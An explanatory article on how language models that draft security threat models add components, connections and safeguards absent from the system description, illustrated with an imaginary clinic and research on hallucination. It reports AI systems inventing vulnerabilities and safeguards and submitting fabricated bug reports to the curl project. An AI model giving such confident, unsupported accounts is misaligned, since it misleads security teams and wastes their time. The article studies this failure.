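# Keeping AI-generated threat models faithful to the system they describe

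## Threat models, system configurations and invented components

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a particular system, where, and what to do about it. Software teams write one to find security flaws while the design is still easy to change. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners and academics, organises the work around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the result is good enough. The answers inform later decisions about design, development and testing, and about the system once it is in use.

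The Manifesto defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system. An analyst usually works from a configuration, which is the stated description of the system's components, connections, boundaries, settings and safeguards. Each item in a configuration is called an element. Errors can enter when the configuration misdescribes the system or when the threat model departs from the configuration.

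The second kind of error has become more pressing now that language models write parts of threat models. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a tool that drafts threat models from design documents and earlier threat models. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a set of programs that use language models to read a code repository and write out threats and attack steps. It lists as a risk that the models can invent threats or steps that do not apply to the target system.

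### Describing a system and its threats

Most threat modelling starts with a data flow diagram, which shows a system as external parties, processes, data stores and the data flows between them. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines each part. A process is a task that takes input and changes or redirects it, such as a web service. A data store holds data, permanently or temporarily. An external party is anything outside the team's direct control, such as a user or another company's service. A data flow is the movement of data between any of these. Diagrams of real systems can be large. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed a market-reporting system with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external parties.

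A much smaller system will serve as the example here, an imaginary clinic with online appointments. Its whole description fits in a table.

| Identifier | Element | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Patient's browser | External party |
| P1 | Web server | Process |
| P2 | Appointment API (a service that other programs call) | Process |
| D1 | Appointments database | Data store |
| E2 | Outside email provider | External party |
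| F1 | E1 to P1 | Data flow; crosses a trust boundary |
| F2 | P1 to P2 | Data flow |
| F3 | P2 to D1 | Data flow |
| F4 | P2 to E2 | Data flow; crosses a trust boundary |

The description mentions no cache (fast temporary storage), no administration page, no message queue (a holding area for messages between programs) and no identity provider (a service that handles logins).

A trust boundary is a line that data crosses between parts of a system that the owner trusts differently. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as an example, and says that calls across such a line often need checks on identity and permission. At the clinic, F1 crosses a trust boundary because it comes from a browser that the clinic does not run, and F4 crosses one because it goes to another company's servers.

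The placement of these boundaries determines which flows analysts examine. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare platform, used eight boundaries. It treated every flow that crossed one as a possible attack path and assumed that flows inside a boundary were secure. An analyst who applied that approach to the clinic would examine F1 and F4 but not F2 or F3.

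STRIDE supplies a list of things that can go wrong. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The Threats To Our Products*, set it out for Microsoft's product teams, although some later papers date it to 2008. It has six categories:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering, or changing data without permission
- repudiation, or denying an action one has taken
- information disclosure, or leaking data
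- denial of service, or making a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have.

The analyst goes through the diagram element by element and asks which categories apply. All six can apply to a process, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external party in the scheme that Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues reproduce in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. At the clinic, an attacker might pose as a patient at E1, or flood P1 with requests until patients cannot reach it. *TRACE* (2026), which compares threat modelling methods, lists dependence on diagram quality among STRIDE's well-documented weaknesses, along with the large number of threats that larger diagrams generate.

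An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. That goal sits at the top, and below it are ways to achieve it, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. Schneier calls these alternatives OR nodes. Steps that must happen together form an AND node. For example, to overhear the combination, the attacker must listen in and also get the owner to say it.

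The analyst marks each of the lowest steps as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any step beneath it is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. One invented step marked possible under an OR node can therefore make a goal look achievable when the real system has no route to it.

### How a language model produces the text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every token in its vocabulary, where xₜ is the next token and x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the prompt and everything generated since. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

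These probabilities depend on the prompt, where the user puts the configuration, and on the model's internal numbers. Training adjusted those numbers using a very large body of other text, including accounts of many other systems. *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kourani, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes generation as prediction from the preceding tokens and from internalised knowledge.

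This basic procedure does not compare the output with the configuration. Shostack (2026) points out in *PHANTOM-B* that all of a model's answers come from the same statistical prediction. The model generates a sentence about the clinic's web server the same way it generates one about a component the clinic lacks, and the two look alike.

### A threat that belongs to another system

Suppose that a model receives the clinic's description and a request for STRIDE threats. One of the answers might read:

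> **Information disclosure.** An attacker who gains access to the internal network connects to the Redis session cache, which does not require a password, and copies the session identifiers of logged-in patients. The attacker can then view and change those patients' appointments. The cache should require authentication, and sessions should expire sooner.

Redis is a real product that keeps data in memory for speed, and web applications often use it to remember who has logged in. The threat is also well written by Microsoft's standard, since it states the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, the attacker's actions and the consequences. The advice is sound for anyone who runs Redis in this way. A cache would not be unusual in such a system either, since Microsoft gives a web cache as a standard example of a data store. A reviewer who knows web applications well but does not have the clinic's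 description to hand would have little reason to object.

However, the clinic's description doesn't mention a cache, a flow between P1 and a cache, session identifiers, or a missing password requirement. One phrase introduced all four, and without them no threat remains, only general advice for a different web application.

Verreydt and colleagues suggest that a useful threat description should be actionable, explain why the threat matters and fit the system. They criticise some AI output for repeating common security knowledge, such as general advice to log every login attempt. Readers can spot such filler. The Redis threat is harder to dismiss because readers tend to take specific detail like this as a sign that the writer has looked at the system.

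Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* describes a similar difficulty with a threat model that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote for a code sample. The post calls it a bad threat model that was "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". Its complaints are about organisation, not invented components. For example, the list of assets mixed targets with attack methods.

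### What counts as an ungrounded reference

An ungrounded reference is a mention in generated text of an element or property that the configuration does not support. "Redis session cache" and "does not require a password" are both examples. Whether a reference is ungrounded depends only on the configuration, not on what web applications usually contain.

Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to a related task in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*. They study language models that turn written requirements into class diagrams, which show the kinds of object that a program handles and how they relate. Their evidence rule requires an explicit passage in the prompt to justify every element that the model commits to. In one case, the requirements for a film shop stated that an unavailable film "is ordered", and DeepSeek-R1 added a supplier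 and a restocking order. Rahmanian and colleagues counted both as unsupported, although both were sensible additions. They describe structural errors in software models as "deceptively plausible" because a fabricated class can pass a quick inspection and still influence later design work.

People find such a rule harder to apply than it sounds. For a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *LLM-based Privacy Specification and Data Flow Diagram Derivation for Privacy Analysis*, Gehrig (2026) asked 12 people to rate data flow diagrams of an online bookshop. The instructions told them to treat the written description as the absolute reference and set aside what they knew about bookshops. Each of the four diagrams produced by GPT-5.3-Codex had at least one rater who reported content that was not in the text, as did 4 of the 15 diagrams drawn by people. The comparison is rough,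 because each model-made diagram had six raters and each human one had one or two. The raters' disagreement is stronger evidence that the rule is hard to apply, since pairs who looked at the same model-made diagram agreed only 57% of the time on whether it had any such content.

Several other faults resemble ungrounded references but need different checks. *ThreatForest*, for example, uses automatic checks to reject output that names non-existent components, but relies on a human expert to flag false positives.

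A false statement about the world is wrong for every system. Shostack uses the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense, such as a citation to a work that does not exist. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes a more dangerous case, in which generated code calls for a software package that nobody has published. An attacker can then publish a malicious package under that name. A search of public package lists would show that the package is missing. A similar search on the clinic threat would confirm its general claims, that Redis exists and that an open session cache is dangerous, so this kind of fact-checking would miss the threat.

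A threat can also be wrong about a component the system does have. Suppose the model had written that an attacker could read other patients' appointments by flooding P2 with requests. P2 is in the configuration, so the reference is grounded, but the reasoning is wrong because flooding a service makes it unavailable and does not in itself reveal data.

Giving a model a list of valid names does not guarantee that it will describe the named parts correctly. Kourani and colleagues tried to provoke such errors by giving models descriptions of business processes with the steps in reverse order. The prompt listed the valid step names so that the test would measure only order. For a sales process, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a diagram that scored 0.44 for similarity to the conventional order and 0.08 for similarity to the described order, where 1 is a perfect match. When the prompt also told the model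 to disregard background knowledge, similarity to the conventional order fell to 0.08 and similarity to the described order rose to 0.40.

A threat model has an omission when it fails to address something in the configuration that it should. A clinic threat model that never considers F4 has an omission, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Omissions are easy to miss in polished work. Shostack recalls a student who called an AI-generated diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries.

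Finding most known vulnerabilities is also weak evidence that a tool doesn't invent threats. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) ran the ThreMoLIA tool on a practice banking application with 63 known vulnerabilities. The tool's best combined result covered 58 of them. The paper acknowledges that this score does not penalise false positives. The tool relies on a separate step to remove hallucinated threats. Adamov and colleagues count a threat as valid if it fits STRIDE, even if it matches no known vulnerability. This is reasonable because a threat model covers what could go wrong as well as flaws already found.

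### Complete and partial readings of a configuration

Whether the Redis cache counts as invented depends on whether one treats the configuration as complete. Under what logicians call the closed-world assumption, a component missing from the configuration does not exist. Under the open-world assumption, it may exist but not have been recorded yet.

If the description is taken as complete, the clinic has no cache, so the Redis threat is false and the reviewer should delete it. If the description is taken as partial, it doesn't establish whether the clinic has a cache. The reference to Redis is still ungrounded, because the text presents it as fact without a source, but it could be correct, so the reviewer should ask the clinic's staff. "Invented" means contrary to the configuration in the first case and asserted without evidence in the second.

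The readings also differ over absences, which are easier to overlook. On the complete reading, the configuration supports the statement that the clinic has no identity provider, and a threat may rely on it. On the partial reading, that statement is itself an ungrounded reference, because a missing entry doesn't show that the component is absent. The same applies to safeguards. On the partial reading, a threat that depends on the clinic having no limit on login attempts needs evidence that the limit is absent.

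Guidance for practitioners leans towards the partial reading. Microsoft describes a data flow diagram as a simplified view that leaves out detail, and its page on diagram elements warns that a team that doesn't account for every part risks deploying a vulnerable system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto advises against pursuing a perfect representation. If the clinic did run a cache that nobody had drawn, reading the diagram as strictly complete would mean discarding a threat that its staff needed to see.

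Checking is much easier when the written description is treated as complete. Gehrig's raters, like Rahmanian and colleagues, could mark an addition as an error only because they treated the text as the whole standard. The drawback is that, under the evidence rule, adding a supplier to the film shop's design is an error, even though a shop that orders films presumably orders them from someone and a developer might well want the supplier included.

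A team can combine the two. It might declare the clinic's list of components complete, because someone has checked it against what the clinic runs, and treat the settings of those components as partial. The Redis cache would then contradict the configuration, but whether D1 encrypts its contents would remain unknown. A team needs to state its choice of reading alongside the configuration. Otherwise, two reviewers who accept every line of the clinic's description can still disagree about whether the cache is a mistake.

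## What language models add to a system, and why

The Redis threat contained several kinds of additions, and models can also add safeguards. The table gives another clinic example of each kind.

| Kind of addition | Claim in a threat model | What the configuration contains |
|---|---|---|
| Component | An attacker guesses the password for the administration page. | No administration page |
| Connection | An attacker who controls the web server (P1) queries the appointments database (D1) directly. | No flow between P1 and D1, only a route through P2 |
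| Over-specific detail | The web server accepts TLS 1.0, an outdated encryption protocol. | P1 and F1, with no protocol or version |
| Vulnerability | The appointment API (P2) lets any patient open any appointment by changing its number. | P2, with nothing about its permission checks |
| Safeguard | Encryption of D1 limits the harm from a stolen copy. | D1, with nothing about encryption |

Invented components are the easiest to check for, because a reviewer can compare each name with the configuration. They are also common. In threat statements, *ThreatForest*'s model-based scoring flagged references to components missing from the system's description more often than any other defect. Invented connections are harder to notice because both ends are real. P1 and D1 are both in the clinic's configuration, so a reviewer who checked only the names would accept the second threat in the table.

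Some over-specific details are real but misdescribed. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which tests language models on threat research, includes a case in which a model reported the identifier of a code change as the fingerprint of a file linked to an attack. Other details are made up. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* describes generated code that calls for invented packages and for versions that nobody has released.

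Vulnerabilities need more care, since a threat model should include weaknesses that nobody has confirmed. "If P2 does not check who owns an appointment, one patient could read another's" is a reasonable threat for the clinic because it presents the weakness as a condition, whereas the version in the table presents it as a fact. Claiming a safeguard, such as encryption on D1, instead makes a threat look smaller, so a reviewer may drop the threat.

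If the clinic's staff treat only the list of components and flows as complete, the first two claims in the table contradict the configuration. The other three lack support but could be true.

### Errors in class diagrams

The closest detailed study of such additions concerns class diagrams. Rahmanian and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 20 exercises from teaching materials and ran each one three times at different levels of randomness. They examined the finished diagrams and the reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before an answer, and annotated all 60 traces by hand. They applied their evidence rule to every class, relationship, attribute, quantity and operation.

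They sorted the errors into eleven sub-types, grouped by the stage where each arises. "Code" here means PlantUML, a text format that software turns into the diagram.

| Stage | Sub-type | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reasoning | Unsupported entity | Adds a class that the requirements do not mention |
| Prompt to reasoning | Unsupported relation | Asserts a relationship, or its direction or quantity, without support |
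| Prompt to reasoning | Over-specific detail | Invents attributes, data types, quantities or operations |
| Prompt to reasoning | Missed requirement | Leaves out something that the requirements state |
| Reasoning to code | Dropped step | Plans an element but leaves it out of the code |
| Reasoning to code | Fabricated code | Writes an element into the code that the reasoning never planned |
| Reasoning to code | Contradiction | Writes code that conflicts with the plan on quantity, direction or type |
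| Reasoning to code | Structural mismatch | Swaps the planned construct for another, such as an attribute for a class |
| Within the reasoning | Speculative branch | Raises alternatives without evidence from the requirements |
| Within the reasoning | Goal drift | Puts appearance or simplicity ahead of the requirements |
| Within the reasoning | Tool misuse | Uses the diagram notation incorrectly |

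The first three sub-types correspond to the invented components, connections and details in the clinic examples. Class diagrams do not record vulnerabilities or safeguards, so the study has no equivalent for those. Missed requirements and dropped steps are omissions, which count towards the totals just as additions do.

The supplier that DeepSeek-R1 added to the film shop is an unsupported entity. In its trace, the model wrote a question about whether the system needed to handle reordering from a supplier. It then wrote that it might need supplier and restocking classes, although nothing in the requirements indicated whether it did. Another exercise, about a doctor's office similar to the clinic, referred only to "new patient information", and the model added attributes such as a date of birth. Rahmanian and colleagues counted these attributes as over-specific details.

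Prompt-to-reasoning errors made up 30.9% of the errors in the DeepSeek-R1 traces. The team then annotated 20 traces from a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same exercises, and the share was 56.7%. Both figures are shares of the errors found, so they do not mean that the newer model invented something in 56.7% of its diagrams.

Much of the rise in the share of prompt-to-reasoning errors comes from other errors becoming rarer. Reasoning-to-code errors fell from 48.2% of the total to 5.8%. The paper's counts work out to about 7 errors per trace for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Prompt-to-reasoning errors rose from about 2.2 per trace to about 3, an increase of roughly a third. This comparison is rough because the newer model produced only 20 traces, all at one level of randomness.

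Most prompt-to-reasoning errors in both models were unsupported relations or over-specific details. These made up about two in three of DeepSeek-R1's prompt-to-reasoning errors and about seven in ten of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, or 39.4% of all DeepSeek-V4-Pro's errors. If threat models follow the same pattern, a check that covers only component names will miss most of what the language model adds.

The prompt-to-reasoning counts are fairly reliable. Two annotators separately annotated 40 of the DeepSeek-R1 traces, and their agreement on these errors had an F1 score of 80%, where 100% would mean they marked exactly the same errors. Their agreement on faults within the reasoning was only 62%. In a larger run, two other language models annotated DeepSeek-R1's work on 120 further descriptions, and the prompt-to-reasoning share was 37.0%.

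Rahmanian and colleagues also noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often quoted the requirements just before taking an unsupported step. In one exercise, its trace repeated a sentence about how a project creates and updates its work products. The model then treated the requirements and the finished system as parts that could not exist without the project. The sentence supports some relationship between the project and these products, but not that kind of dependence. The team did not count how often this happened.

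A clinic threat could have the same fault. For example, "F4 sends data to an outside email provider, so an attacker who steals the provider's access key from P2 can send messages to patients" cites a real flow, but that flow doesn't show that P2 stores a key. Reviewers should check that a cited element exists and that it supports the claim attached to it.

The study has two limits. It used teaching exercises and models from one family, and a written trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The study can therefore show where an unsupported element first appears in the trace, but not why the model produced it.

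### Knowledge of typical systems

The best-supported explanation is that models fill in what similar systems usually contain. For example, models tended to redraw Kourani and colleagues' reversed business processes in the conventional order. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) provides further evidence that is closer to security work.

The study used attack graphs, which map the positions an attacker can reach in a system and the steps between them. The graphs covered seven scenarios, including ransomware and the theft of payment cards from shops. Four models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) were asked to rebuild each graph from partial information. The most detailed prompt gave the scenario's name, a description, and the names and costs of the available security controls, while the least detailed gave only the names of the controls. Every prompt also stated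 the correct number of positions and steps.

The same four models then scored the results out of 10. The score for how closely the rebuilt graph matched the real one in meaning fell from 7.38 with the fullest prompts to 5.72 with the sparsest. The score for realistic and coherent attack paths fell much less, from 9.11 to 8.54. With less information, the graphs were less faithful to the real scenario but looked almost as convincing.

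This is good evidence that models can produce a believable system without having its description, but weaker evidence about how often they do so unprompted. The models were told to produce a plausible graph and could not leave gaps, and models rather than security experts scored the results.

Malacaria and Zhang also had models rate sets of controls for the payment-card scenario using the supplied graph. The models consistently gave higher ratings to a set that prioritized point-to-point encryption, a well-known protection for card data, although that set was not the best at covering the graph's attack paths. Malacaria and Zhang attribute this to knowledge from outside the graph. The effect disappeared when the models gave verbal ratings instead of numbers, so it depends partly on how the task is set.

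### When the supplied text differs from what a model has learned

Other researchers have tested more directly whether models follow a supplied text over their training. Results depend heavily on the kind of conflict.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a false sentence, such as one giving the wrong name for a film's director, before a factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Following the supplied text would be the right behaviour in threat modelling, where the configuration should take priority over general knowledge. However, when the models had already given their own answer before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second test, all five models in the study were more likely to keep their answer if the fact was well known.

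The order of steps in a threat-modelling tool may therefore matter. If a tool asks a model what clinic systems usually look like before supplying the configuration, the model could be harder to correct. This is an inference, because Jeripity Venkata did not test system descriptions.

Models follow a text less closely when it is less believable. Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2025) told models to answer multiple-choice questions using only a passage. They first established what each model believed, then wrote passages that agreed with or contradicted that belief. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages that matched its beliefs.

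System descriptions are rarely that strange, but designs can be unusual. A clinic might let patients book without logging in, for example. If the result carries over, a model is most likely to describe the standard arrangement instead of the actual one when the design is unusual.

The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model relies on the text it is given or its own knowledge. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models false passages about past news events. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to settle any conflict with the answer it believed, the model repeated the passage's false claim in 42.7% of cases. With the same questions and passages, it repeated the false claim in 74.8% of cases when told to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or abstain.

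Lai and Huang wanted models to resist false text, whereas a threat-modelling team wants them to give the configuration priority. Their results suggest that the team should say so in the prompt. But under the second prompt, GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. A similar prompt for the clinic might remove some valid threats along with some invented ones.

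These experiments used text that contradicted the model, but the clinic's problem is usually missing information, as with the cache. According to *Thomson* (2026), a benchmark called FaithEval includes 2,400 questions of this type. One gives figures for solo driving in 2009 and for carpooling in 2015, then asks which group was larger in 2009. The correct answer is "unknown" because the text gives no carpooling figure for 2009.

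Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, created this kind of gap by deleting the evidence needed to answer questions about scientific papers, then measured how often a model correctly declined to answer. Qwen3-4B, a small model, did so only 22.0% of the time.

Most of these findings come from models that newer ones have replaced. The most recent models in the conflict tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a study from May 2026. Sun and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Two of the studies appeared in November 2026, but Lai and Huang used models such as GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, and Xu and colleagues used small models. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages should not be read as those models' error rates.

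### Thin descriptions

A short description leaves a model more to fill in. Rahmanian and colleagues found some support for this in the DeepSeek-R1 traces, where more complex requirements tended to come with fewer errors. The correlation between the complexity of the requirements and the number of errors was −0.325 overall and −0.375 for prompt-to-reasoning errors alone.

This may seem backwards until one looks at how the study measured complexity:

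Complexity = (0.4 × sentences + 0.2 × words + 0.2 × unique words + 0.2 × words left after removing common ones) ÷ 10

The formula mostly measures length. Longer requirements may contain more explicit facts and leave less room for guesses, but Rahmanian and colleagues call that explanation speculative because the score does not measure clarity. The correlation is modest and comes from one model. The 60 traces cover only 20 separate exercises, so there are fewer than 60 independent cases. The correlation does not show that adding text to a description would reduce errors.

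The attack-graph experiment is better evidence because Malacaria and Zhang removed information deliberately. Removing the scenario's description lowered the match in meaning only from 7.42 to 6.99, but removing its name as well lowered it to 5.72. A label such as "ransomware campaign" was apparently enough for the models to supply much of the usual graph.

That worked because the researchers had based the graphs on well-documented attacks. The label "clinic with online appointments" would probably also lead a model to describe a standard system, which might well include a session cache. Together, the two studies moderately support the idea that thin descriptions are a cause of such additions. They also suggest that a description should state how the system differs from others of its kind.

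### Fixed numbers of threats and examples in the prompt

A prompt that demands a set number of threats may lead a model to list some that the configuration doesn't support. Suppose a template asks for ten spoofing threats against the clinic. In the usual STRIDE scheme, spoofing applies only to the clinic's two external parties and two processes. The model would have to find several distinct threats for each one or invent something else to impersonate, such as an identity provider.

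There is weak evidence that a fixed target for the number of threats leads models to invent things. *ThreatForest* produced exactly 12 threats for each of seven applications, although the attack trees ranged from 116 to 333 total steps per application. A fixed target would produce this uniform count, but the count does not show that a target was in use or that it led to inventions.

The same evaluation offers slight evidence that asking for more threats may lower their scores. A single request to Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 87 attack steps per application, while the full set of programs, using the same model, produced 240. Threat statements from the single request scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.63 for the full set. The two setups differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of asking for more. A proper test would vary only the number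 of threats requested.

Examples in the prompt could also introduce elements that the system doesn't have. A sample threat about an administration page shows the model what format to use, but the model may also copy the page into the clinic's threat model.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), which studied rules that language models write to detect network attacks. Without proof-of-concept material, which demonstrates how an attack works, 2.81% of the rules cited network addresses or known vulnerabilities absent from the supplied context. The figure was 12.91% when the models had that material.

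This is only a correlation, and the material was a description of an attack, not a sample answer. The increase was largest in models that had trouble with long prompts, so prompt length may partly explain it. The paper suggests that the models had memorised parts of existing detection rules during training. Watching for elements copied from examples is reasonable, but this study does not show how often that happens.

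### Training that rewards an answer

A model could often avoid inventing details by stating that the configuration does not give the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing discourage models from doing so.

Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns in a large body of text. They compare generating a statement with the simpler task of classifying a statement as valid or invalid. Under their assumptions, the two error rates are related approximately as follows:

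Generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate

Classification is difficult when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will give wrong answers for at least 20% of birthdays. The clinic's components are like birthdays because general knowledge of clinics cannot settle whether this one has a cache. Here, however, the prompt contains a description that the model could use.

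Developers then train models further and judge them on benchmarks. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

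They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for an answer becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Human preferences may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. Training on those ratings can favour a plausible made-up answer over "I don't know".

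Researchers disagree about whether such errors are avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model hallucinates on some possible input. Kalai and colleagues respond that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be much less flexible than a general model, but that may be acceptable for a narrow question such as whether an element is in the clinic's configuration.

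Kalai and colleagues offer a theory and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not test whether these incentives make models depart from a supplied document. Xu and colleagues came closer to testing this in an experiment with on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and learns from a larger model's assessment of them.

The training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions about scientific papers from 49.0% to 52.4%. The researchers then changed a fact in each paper so that it supported a different answer. Among questions the model had answered correctly from the original paper, it kept the old answer 35.8% of the time, up from 20.1% before training. When the evidence was missing, it correctly declined to answer 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0%.

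Outdated answers increased by about 5 percentage points where the untrained model weakly preferred the original answer, and by about 20 points where it strongly preferred it. Training therefore seems to have strengthened the model's existing preferences. This is direct evidence that a model can become more accurate while relying less on the supplied text, though only for small models answering questions about research papers.

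The loss from training was avoidable. When Xu and colleagues showed the larger model the exact passage that determined each answer, the small model's accuracy rose to 60.6%, and it kept outdated answers 14.8% of the time, less often than before any training.

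## What an invented component costs in security work

Developers, testers and auditors act on a threat model, often without the clinic's description in front of them, so the Redis threat can do harm once it leaves the draft.

### From the threat list to the audit record

Suppose the clinic's reviewer accepts the Redis threat. The team opens a ticket titled "Require a password on the session cache". A developer searches the server settings and finds no cache. Another team or the hosting company might run one, so the developer asks around before closing the ticket.

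Meanwhile, a tester uses the threat model to write a test plan. One test tries to connect to the cache without a password. The connection fails because the cache doesn't exist, but it would also fail if the cache were well protected, so the tester records a pass.

Months later, an auditor asks how the clinic dealt with each threat. The records show a threat, a closed ticket and a passed test. They are consistent, but they describe a system the clinic doesn't have. Removing the mistake now means correcting four documents, when at the start it would have meant deleting one paragraph.

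The clinic's staff have spent time on a cache that doesn't exist, and real threats may have waited as a result. The passed test also gives the clinic unwarranted confidence. The documented cases of these problems below come from related security work, not from threat models.

### Time spent on nothing

The following illustration uses made-up numbers. A threat model lists 200 threats, 10% of them depend on an ungrounded reference, and a reviewer takes 15 minutes to dismiss each of those:

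200 × 0.10 × 15 minutes = 300 minutes, or 5 hours

A team could spare five hours once, but it loses that time again whenever it generates a new threat model. The five hours also don't include the time that developers and testers spend on threats the reviewer failed to dismiss.

The best-known real case is curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet that many other products include. Its developers received a stream of AI-written reports about vulnerabilities that did not exist. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, examines one of them in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. He found that the report blamed a function that was not in curl's code and described a debugging session and a crash that never happened. He also mentions the burnout of saying "This isn't real" many times a day. He says assessing a report takes hours to days, although that figure covers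 all reports and the better ones take longer.

curl had paid rewards for vulnerability reports since 2019. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, lists what Stenberg tried before ending the payments. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough.

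The project ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, which *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". It also moved its reports from the bug-reporting platform HackerOne to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake. The project returned to HackerOne within weeks but did not restore the rewards.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports to curl have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that AI-assisted reports are now typically accurate, though too wordy. The case is therefore good evidence of the harm fabrications cause, but not of how often current models produce them.

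The improvement may not carry over to threat models. Someone who reports a flaw in code can include a program that triggers it, which the maintainers can run. A threat model often describes a design that nobody has built yet, so there may be nothing to run.

### Real threats crowded out

Suppose the clinic has time to fix ten problems before its website opens. The Redis threat concerns access to patients' appointments, so the team will probably rank it highly. If it takes one of the ten places, a real threat has to wait, such as an appointment email going to the wrong patient over F4. The harm depends on how serious that real threat is, not on how many hours the team spends on the Redis threat.

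curl's recent experience shows how little spare attention a security team may have. Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October 2026 describes a stretch with about 10 new reports a day, which took up most of a working week. Since 26 October, the project has asked reporters to post findings of low or medium severity in public, a change that Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes entirely to the number of reports. Most of these reports were accurate, so inventions did not cause the overload. But every invented threat would draw on the same hours.

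*CyberThreat-Eval* measured a related problem in the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company. In one task, models decided which of 488 articles about security incidents deserved further study. They accepted most of the articles that did, but also many that did not. Analysts in the same team said that studying the incident in one article typically takes several hours, so each wrong acceptance could waste that much of an analyst's time. The models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are much less capable than current models.

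### False assurance from invented safeguards

The clinic's description doesn't state whether patients have to log in. Someone who is not a patient might therefore be able to open the website and read other people's appointments. A model could find this threat and still get it wrong:

> **Information disclosure.** A person other than the patient could view an appointment through the web server (P1). The login check on P1 prevents this. **Status: mitigated.**

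P1 is real and the threat is sensible to raise, but the login check lacks support. If P1 has no such check, anyone who can reach the website can read the appointments, even though the threat model lists the problem as handled.

| Stage | Invented target: the Redis cache | Invented safeguard: the login check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat list | One threat too many | A real threat marked as handled |
| Ticket | A task with nothing to fix | No task |
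| Test plan | A test of something that isn't there | No test, unless the team also tests safeguards |
| Audit record | A risk that never existed, recorded as closed | An open risk, recorded as closed |

Inventing a safeguard is usually a worse mistake than inventing a target. An invented target creates work, and the people doing that work may notice that the target doesn't exist. When the safeguard is invented, people skip the work that would have exposed the error.

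The five-hour illustration does not account for invented safeguards. Suppose the list of 200 threats also contains the invented login check, and the reviewer overlooks it. The reviewer still spends five hours dismissing invented threats, while the most serious flaw in the system goes unfixed. None of the studies described so far counts invented safeguards separately, so it is unclear how often models add them.

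Wrong details can also give security teams false assurance. Teams search their computers for the fingerprints of malicious files. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, a model mistook a code-change identifier for one of these fingerprints. A search for that identifier would find nothing even on an infected machine, and the team might conclude that the machine was clean.

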